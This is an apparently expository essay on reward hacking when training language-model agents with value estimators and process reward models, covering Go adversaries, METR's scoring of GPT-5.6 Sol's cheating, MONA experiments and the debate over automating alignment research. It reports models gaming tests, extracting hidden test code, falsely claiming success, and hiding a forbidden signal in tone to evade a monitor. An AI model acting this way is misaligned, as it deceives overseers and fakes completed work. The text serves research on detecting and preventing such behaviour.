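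Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defence and two others. They trained new adversaries against each:

| Defence | New adversary's win rate at 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|
| Self-play from attack positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an adversary and then a defender | 42% |
| A Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

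The first two defences helped, since the undefended KataGo lost 82% of its games even with a million simulations. But they worked best against attacks already used against the program. After nine rounds, the final defender beat all eight earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and human players would find them no harder to handle. One attack was different and led KataGo to give away two stones.

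Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because changing the type of network didn't remove it. A program that only plays copies of itself rarely faces an opponent that steers the game into its blind spots.

### Language models that exploit a process reward model

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on AIME 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. They tried two public reward models. Skywork's predicts the chance of success after each step, and the reward was its prediction after the last step. Qwen's is designed to find the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest step score.

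| Reward model | Score during training | True accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed solutions |
| Qwen, 7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 updates | Fell to 0% | "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." |

The Skywork model is the closer match to a value estimator. Using its last prediction as the reward, without the final result, drops the last credit, R − V(sₙ), which is the mistake described earlier.

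To find out what had raised the Skywork score, the researchers used a language model to reword the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The policy's average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. The researchers attribute the lost 43% of the gain to style. The rest isn't evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy barely rose. Low accuracy alone means little, since AIME problems are very hard for a model this small, but the large rise in score without a similar rise in accuracy shows that the scoring failed.

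Reinforcement learning found a way to get a perfect score from the Qwen model with a single empty sentence, a weakness that tests on existing solutions did little to reveal. Rewording ordinary solutions changed the scores from the Qwen model and a larger Skywork model by less than 0.1 in most cases. The researchers also searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A 100-token string raised the small Skywork model's average score on eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92, but the same kind of attack failed on the Qwen model.

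Other training runs followed a similar course. In one run by Cheng and colleagues, the policy learned to write "Thank you." instead of a solution, and its process scores rose while its true accuracy dropped sharply. In another version, the training formula penalized solutions with more steps, and the policy learned to put everything into one step, leaving the reward model no separate steps to judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that earned process reward for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training, it repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

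Not every run ends this way. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on the verdicts of a process reward model that explains its judgement of each step before it judges the whole solution. The policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.9% for one trained on true answers. The researchers also blocked some exploits by giving no reward to solutions with several final answers or with text after the answer. The policy clearly improved without true answers, but its lead is modest evidence that process scores were the better signal, because three of the benchmarks have 40 questions or fewer.

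### A test procedure

Developers can run the first four of the following tests before training and the fifth throughout. The thresholds are rules of thumb based on sampling error, not established standards.

1. *Calibration by score band.* Collect finished runs from the current policy that the estimator hasn't trained on. Take one state from each, since states from the same run share a result, and group them by estimate: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each band, the average estimate should match the pass rate. With 400 runs in a band near 0.80, the pass rate has a standard error of 0.02. Stop if any band is off by more than two standard errors and by more than the credit of a typical subtask. The top bands matter most, because training pushes the policy towards them. A pass here isn't enough, since an estimator that gave every state 0.60 would be perfectly calibrated for the repair agent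 but couldn't tell its subtasks apart.

2. *Ranking of sibling subtasks.* From a saved state, let the policy propose several next subtasks, and run fresh continuations from each. VinePPO's researchers found that PPO's value networks did little better than guessing on such a test. For the debugger and the text search, with action values of 0.82 and 0.58, 40 continuations of each put the difference at 2.4 standard errors. Over 100 pairs with clear differences, a guess picks the better subtask 50 times, with a standard error of 5. Stop if the estimator picks it fewer than 60 times, or if its top-scored subtasks succeed no more often than randomly chosen ones. The continuations must come from the policy in training.

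3. *Repeated identical branches.* Run the same subtask from the same snapshot in two groups of 40 runs. If its action value is 0.70, the difference between the two pass rates should have a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the groups often differ by 0.24, as much as the debugger and the text search, the ranking test can't be trusted. Stop until the snapshots restore everything that affects the result.

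4. *Held-out kinds of subtask.* A random test set contains the same kinds of work as the training set. Remove a whole kind, such as every repair that involves a database, retrain the estimator, and repeat the first two tests on what was removed. The Go defences are a warning here, since they handled familiar attacks but not close variants. If the ranking falls to chance, don't use the credit on kinds of work that the training data lacks.

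5. *True outcomes beside credited progress.* At regular intervals during training, run the hidden tests on new attempts and compare the pass rate with the average estimate just before the tests. Suppose the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.75 while the pass rate over 400 attempts only rises from 0.60 to 0.61. The gap of 0.14 is almost six standard errors, so training on the credit should stop. The same comparison at earlier subtask boundaries can catch states that the estimator overrates midway. These checks have to be frequent. In the run where Cheng and colleagues doubled the step scores, training broke down within five updates, while they saved the model only every 50.

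When the fifth test fails, rewording the latest attempts, as Tiwari and colleagues did, can reveal whether style is part of the problem.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the estimator on new attempts | Fresh runs with true results | Errors in states the policy hasn't reached yet |
| Combine several estimators | Training and running each one | Errors that the estimators share |
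| Limit how far the policy changes | Slower real improvement | Exploitation within the limit, or later |
| Keep the true outcome as the main reward | A true result for many attempts | Noise, and flaws in the outcome itself |

Retraining works because a policy that learns to reach overrated states also produces the outcomes that show they are overrated. Neither Tiwari et al. nor Cheng et al. updated their reward models during training, though Cheng et al. call such updates essential. The Go results suggest that retraining can take many rounds. In the nine-round defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

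Retraining may also need to be combined with other methods. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model read recent attempts during training and write penalties for behaviours that the reward model seemed to overrate. Without penalties, the score kept rising while performance on outside benchmarks eventually declined. The penalties improved results even after the researchers had retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had found. These experiments covered counselling and creative writing and used reward models trained on human preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about estimators trained on measured outcomes.

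Averaging several estimators helps to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose each estimator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. A single estimator then overrates its top-rated option among 16 equally good ones by 0.18 on average. Averaging four estimators reduces this to 0.09 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.14 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more estimators can't reduce it below 0.12. Estimators trained on the same runs are likely to share errors, and all four could rely on the "fix verified" note. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining reward models that fail in different ways, but didn't test this.

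The usual limit on policy change is a penalty on the *KL divergence*, the average of log(π_new / π_old) over the new policy's choices. If the estimator's errors at the old policy's choices are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy at divergence D can raise its average overrating by at most

σ√(2D)

Always taking the top-scored of 16 options gives D = 1.84 and, when σ = 0.1, a bound of 0.19. Halving the bound requires cutting D to 0.46, which also limits real improvement. The bound fails if errors in rare states are much larger than a normal distribution would predict, as in Go.

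Training can fail completely without such limits. In *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), a language model was trained to reach a target number by arithmetic, using a reward model that scored whole answers. Without a KL penalty or a restriction to likely tokens, the language model's performance quickly dropped to zero while many wrong answers got high scores. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Deng, Huang and colleagues restrict weight updates to directions typical of clean training runs. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, this delayed reward hacking but didn't rule it out.

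Keeping the true outcome as the main reward gives the most direct protection, because a run that the estimator overrated still gets its real score. This doesn't help if the policy can game the outcome. It can take little effort where answers are easy to check. True answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to stabilise the main runs of Cheng and colleagues. Another option is to use the outcome to decide whether process scores count. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Posterior-GRPO, a method for code generation in which the process reward depends on the result of running the code.

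A low λ in generalised advantage estimation gives the true outcome little influence on the credit for earlier steps. Training therefore still reinforces a step that leads to an overrated state, even though the credits for the run add up to the right total. Developers who doubt their estimator can raise λ towards 1, but this makes the credit noisier.

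## When the measured outcome is not the wanted outcome

A value estimator can predict the measured outcome perfectly and still reward cheating, because any fault in how developers measure that outcome carries over into the credit.

Suppose an agent can change the folder that holds the tests for a repair, and it starts with a 0.50 chance of passing them. An honest repair raises that chance to 0.60, and editing the tests raises it to 0.95. The starting chance is lower than both because careless patches usually fail. The honest repair therefore gets a credit of +0.10, and the edit gets +0.45.

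Those credits are exact, so a better estimator wouldn't change them. The checks in the previous section would also miss the problem, because the estimates match the pass rates throughout training and the estimator correctly ranks the edit as more likely to pass. Once the agent edits the tests in every run, the pass rate is 0.95 and the agent no longer fixes any bugs.

Accurate estimates help the agent learn to cheat faster. It takes about ten runs of each choice before the edit's lead is two standard errors from zero if the agent learns from final results alone, but one run of each is enough with exact values. The estimator also credits preparation for cheating. Suppose that after discovering it can change the folder, an agent edits the tests half the time and makes an honest repair otherwise. Its chance of passing is then 0.775, so the discovery alone is credited with +0.275.

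Developers can lock the folder, or check for edits and score them as failures. If they catch a share d of the edits, editing has a value of 0.95 × (1 − d), which falls below the 0.60 for an honest repair once they catch more than 37%. But they may catch some kinds of edits more often than others, say 90% of deleted tests and only 10% of subtly weakened ones. Deleting a test then has a value of 0.095 and weakening one has a value of 0.855, so training teaches the agent to weaken tests instead of deleting them.

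### How much the scoring of cheating can matter

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a person. For this model, the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored cheating:

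| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. It doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

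The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 under the standard scoring. If cheating counts as success, the model appears able to do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise.

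An estimator trained on these runs would also depend on whether developers counted cheating as success. If they did, probing for the hidden tests would earn credit as a useful subtask. Even if they counted it as failure, any cheating they missed would still earn credit. METR says it could become more worried if it saw much less misbehavior in future models, since they may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

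### The case for crediting outcomes

A system trained with outcome-based credit can discover good steps that experts would reject. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A supervisor who scored each move by how good it looked would have penalised it. AlphaGo could learn to play it because its training depended on who won. TD-Gammon learned its unorthodox preference for splitting over slotting in the same way.

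Crediting outcomes also doesn't require anyone who can judge each step, which becomes more useful as agents get better at the work than their human supervisors.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that AlphaGo's move 37 was good because Go defines winning exactly. In open-ended work, a strange step with a high predicted outcome may be a discovery or may exploit a fault in the measure, and people can't always tell which. How far to trust such a step depends on how common each case is. If 1% of an agent's runs contain a discovery, 3% contain an exploit, and both score equally well, three in four of the strange, high-scoring runs contain exploits.

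### Supervising the process

Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, argues for supervising the process of a task instead of its outcome. People break the task into steps they understand and judge each step directly. Ought compares this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, without needing results from many similar telescopes.

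Ought has two main objections to outcome measures. The first is that some important tasks, such as forecasting over decades, making policy and doing theoretical research, don't provide usable outcomes. The second is that as systems become more capable, they will game whatever measures they are trained on. Ought expects that systems will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easiest way to get a high score.

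Ought concedes that training a whole system on one measure almost always gives better results on that measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones and did much better on standard benchmarks. Ought hopes that advanced process-based systems would preserve themselves by rejecting changes that make their parts harder to understand. A reader who commented on the argument doubts this, because the people running such a system would face strong pressure to optimise it for results. The reader suggests that modular systems are more likely to survive because developers can train a part once and reuse it with few extra resources.

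Ought also gives an example of a middle design, a system that advises on business decisions. The system considers only actions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, then uses predicted long-term results to choose among those that look about equally good. In the software repair, the supervisor would reject editing the tests but approve both the debugger and the text search. The system would then use a value estimator to choose the debugger, which has the higher action value. This design excludes moves like move 37, because the system can't choose an action the supervisor rejected, however high its predicted value.

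It also depends on the supervisor to catch exploits. Suppose 5% of the plans that the supervisor approves contain a hidden exploit, and these plans get the highest predicted results. An estimator choosing between two approved plans picks one with an exploit about 10% of the time. With 16 plans, this rises to 56%.

### MONA and multi-step exploits

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers don't want. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to prevent reward hacks that need at least two steps to earn the high reward.

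Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

MONA keeps the immediate reward r but replaces V(s′), which is learned from later rewards, with a supervisor's approval:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The supervisor bases its approval on how useful it expects the action to be later, without seeing what the action leads to. A step that prepares an exploit therefore gets no extra credit if the exploit succeeds. In the repair example, discovering that the test folder is writable would earn only what the supervisor thought the discovery was worth, instead of +0.275.

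The researchers compared the two methods on three tasks. Both methods used the same supervision, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. An automatic grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer. It earned more reward than a model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, so the starting point was artificial.

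In a loan decision task, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always matched the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than should be possible without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had learned to signal nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

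An agent on a small grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The task ended when a camera detected a box going in. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval very noisy, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but at some planning lengths they still did well without reward hacking.

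Each task was designed to contain an exploit, so the experiments are good evidence that MONA can remove the incentive to use one, but not that such exploits are common. Another experiment, on collusion between bidders in auctions, was inconclusive because even ordinary training didn't lead to stable collusion.

### Why outcome-trained values can't supply the approval

MONA's approval must not depend on what actually happens after an action. Farquhar and colleagues say this rules out methods such as *Math-Shepherd*, which labels steps by running continuations from them.

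They also tested approval that does depend on outcomes. In the loan task, a frozen model decided on each rewritten application, and the result of that decision determined the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to that signal. A value estimator trained on continuations from a fixed policy gets its labels in the same way, so it would probably bring the exploit back too.

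Ought's middle design also has this problem. A supervisor might approve rewritten applications both with and without the hidden signal, and the predicted results would then favour the ones with it.

Farquhar and colleagues rank sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The supervisor predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Limits the agent to plans the supervisor could carry out |
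| The supervisor predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | The agent may learn to make bad actions look useful |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may spot an exploit and rate it highly |
| The supervisor finishes the task and sees the result | The agent may steer the supervisor into completing an exploit |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
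| The supervisor uses the real final result | The same as ordinary training |

They expect that it will often be right to have the supervisor predict how useful the action is to the agent. Value estimates trained on measured outcomes belong near the bottom of the table because they predict how the agent's own continuations will end.

### What MONA gives up

MONA gets less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning almost by definition, because it doesn't maximise the total. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible to learn AlphaGo's move 37 with MONA, since people didn't foresee why the move was good.

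A MONA agent can still do better than its supervisor. The researchers prove that if the approval equals the value of letting an expert finish the task, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose an expert who has reproduced a bug chooses the debugger and the text search equally often, and succeeds 82% of the time with the debugger but only 70% overall. An agent trained on the expert's exact values would always choose the debugger and succeed at least 82% of the time.

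The MONA paper also proves that if the approval equals the value under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. "Best" here means having the highest measured reward, so if the agent can edit the tests, exact approval of this kind will encourage it to do so. MONA's safety comes from the supervisor's judgement, and more accurate predictions of a faulty measurement would undermine that safety.

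MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to keep steps short enough for a supervisor to judge. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended more monitoring rather than MONA for existing systems. They proposed MONA mainly for future systems whose plans people can't understand. They also warned against training on a weak monitor's judgements, because this can teach an agent to hide its behaviour.

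### Building a signal from subproblems

MONA needs a supervisor who can judge each step. *Iterated amplification* tries to build good judgements out of easier ones, without any external reward. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes a version in which a model learns to answer questions:

1. The system breaks a hard question into smaller ones.
2. The model answers each of them.
3. The system combines the answers into one that should be better than the model could give directly.
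4. The model trains to give the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with harder questions.

The essay compares this to how AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search. Iterated amplification avoids rewards because, according to the essay, nobody knows where to get a reward function that faithfully reflects what people care about. Without rewards, it has no final score to divide among subtasks and no measured outcome for the model to game.

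It also has no final score to correct mistakes. Suppose the model answers each small question correctly 95% of the time, and a hard question needs eight correct answers. If the errors are independent and the system doesn't catch any, the combined answer is right only about 66% of the time. The model then trains on those combined answers, including the wrong ones. Commenters on the essay discuss how a model that consults copies of itself gets no signal like the winner of a game of Go. One agrees in a reply that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and more likely to be stable.

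The method also assumes that the system can break questions up efficiently and combine the answers without distorting what people want. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* cites a 2020 experiment by Ought in which splitting up programming tasks was less efficient than giving each task to one person.

### From measurable work to work nobody can safely measure

Developers might train a value estimator on software repairs and proofs, where they can check the results, and then use it to credit steps in research where they can't check them. The hardest case is *alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers may learn whether a new system is safe only after they release it, when a mistake could be catastrophic.

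In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that training on measurable tasks will be enough. They distinguish *crisp* tasks, which have clear success criteria, from *fuzzy* tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably judge ordinary writing, so they can train models to write well. The problem is fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a much more capable system.

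After training for human approval on such tasks, a larger share of the remaining errors are ones that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from developers' own reports as signs of this problem. On impossible programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Reviewers can currently catch many such errors, but may catch fewer as the tasks become harder to verify.

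Developers could instead train on a *proxy task* that people can check. For instance, to get a model that designs experiments to reveal whether another model is honest, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Bowkis and colleagues object that this training can be no better than the honesty tests. Developers also can't measure how well the skill transfers unless they can evaluate the task they care about. An estimator trained on proxy tasks would have the same weakness, since its accuracy on those tasks doesn't establish its accuracy on the real one.

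Bowkis and colleagues have two doubts about breaking fuzzy tasks into smaller ones, as iterated amplification does. Some of the smaller tasks will still require difficult judgements, though the method helps if they are easier than the original. The results of the smaller tasks may also be hard to combine, because their errors are related. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that an unsafe model is safe. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about once in 10 million cases. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false and would hide the danger if it were, they will all be wrong at least 5% of the time.

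*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the institute's alignment team, adds that the most direct feedback may be too dangerous to collect. Similarly, giving a drug to patients provides more direct evidence than testing it safely in a petri dish, but the drug may kill them.

The note argues that this trade-off is less severe for work that makes AI more capable or profitable. Developers can train a system to trade with pretend money, then with real money, and perhaps then to increase the value of a company. Each stage is riskier than the last but still gives them usable feedback. By contrast, nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the system.

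### Grounds for optimism

Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that experiments can check. People have a good record of evaluating work in physics and biology, even though science often involves fuzzy questions, such as which experiment to run next or how to interpret a result. He expects much alignment research to be similar. It also has some advantages, because researchers can examine a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve evaluation problems that also affect other kinds of work.

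He is less confident about research that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, because humans have a weaker track record there. He proposes automating experimental work first, then using it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. One such experiment would be to train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2. If the skill carries over, that is some evidence that it will also carry over to problems of difficulty 3, which nobody can check.

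Developers could train a value estimator on repairs that take a person under an hour, then test whether it still ranks subtasks correctly on repairs that take a day. Success would be some evidence that it also works on repairs that take a month. Developers would eventually see the results of those longer repairs too, so they could correct the estimator if it failed.

Carlsmith accepts that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world if it had the chance. But he argues that experiments often support predictions about cases nobody has observed. For example, he can know Bob well enough to be confident that Bob won't stab him, without first handing Bob a knife. On this view, critics have to explain why the untested case is relevantly different from the tested ones.

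Bowkis and colleagues' reasons are that more capable systems may find new ways to misbehave and that a single change can make many pieces of evidence fail at once. Carlsmith acknowledges that testing on progressively harder problems doesn't work if a model deliberately misleads its testers. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, so we already need to check the assumption that models behave the same when tested as they do otherwise. Carlsmith also accepts that mistakes may be more serious in alignment research. A failed training run can usually be repeated, but there may be no second attempt after a flawed safety assessment.

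The disagreement therefore depends partly on the size of the gap between the systems people test and the systems they release. The institute's note names this as a crux, along with how much current experiments can teach people about systems more capable than humans. A commenter on the note argues that progress has been rapid but continuous, and that the gaps between successive models are shrinking. If so, each untested step would be smaller, but an error that testers keep missing could still carry over from one model to the next.

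Both sides propose experiments with research whose answers are already known. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent string theory results from a model's training data, then testing whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving models notes and code from completed projects they haven't seen, and comparing their progress with the original researchers'. Such projects could also test whether a value estimator credits the steps that later proved important. Good results would support using the estimator on similar research still in progress. They would be weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence is safe, because no completed project includes one.
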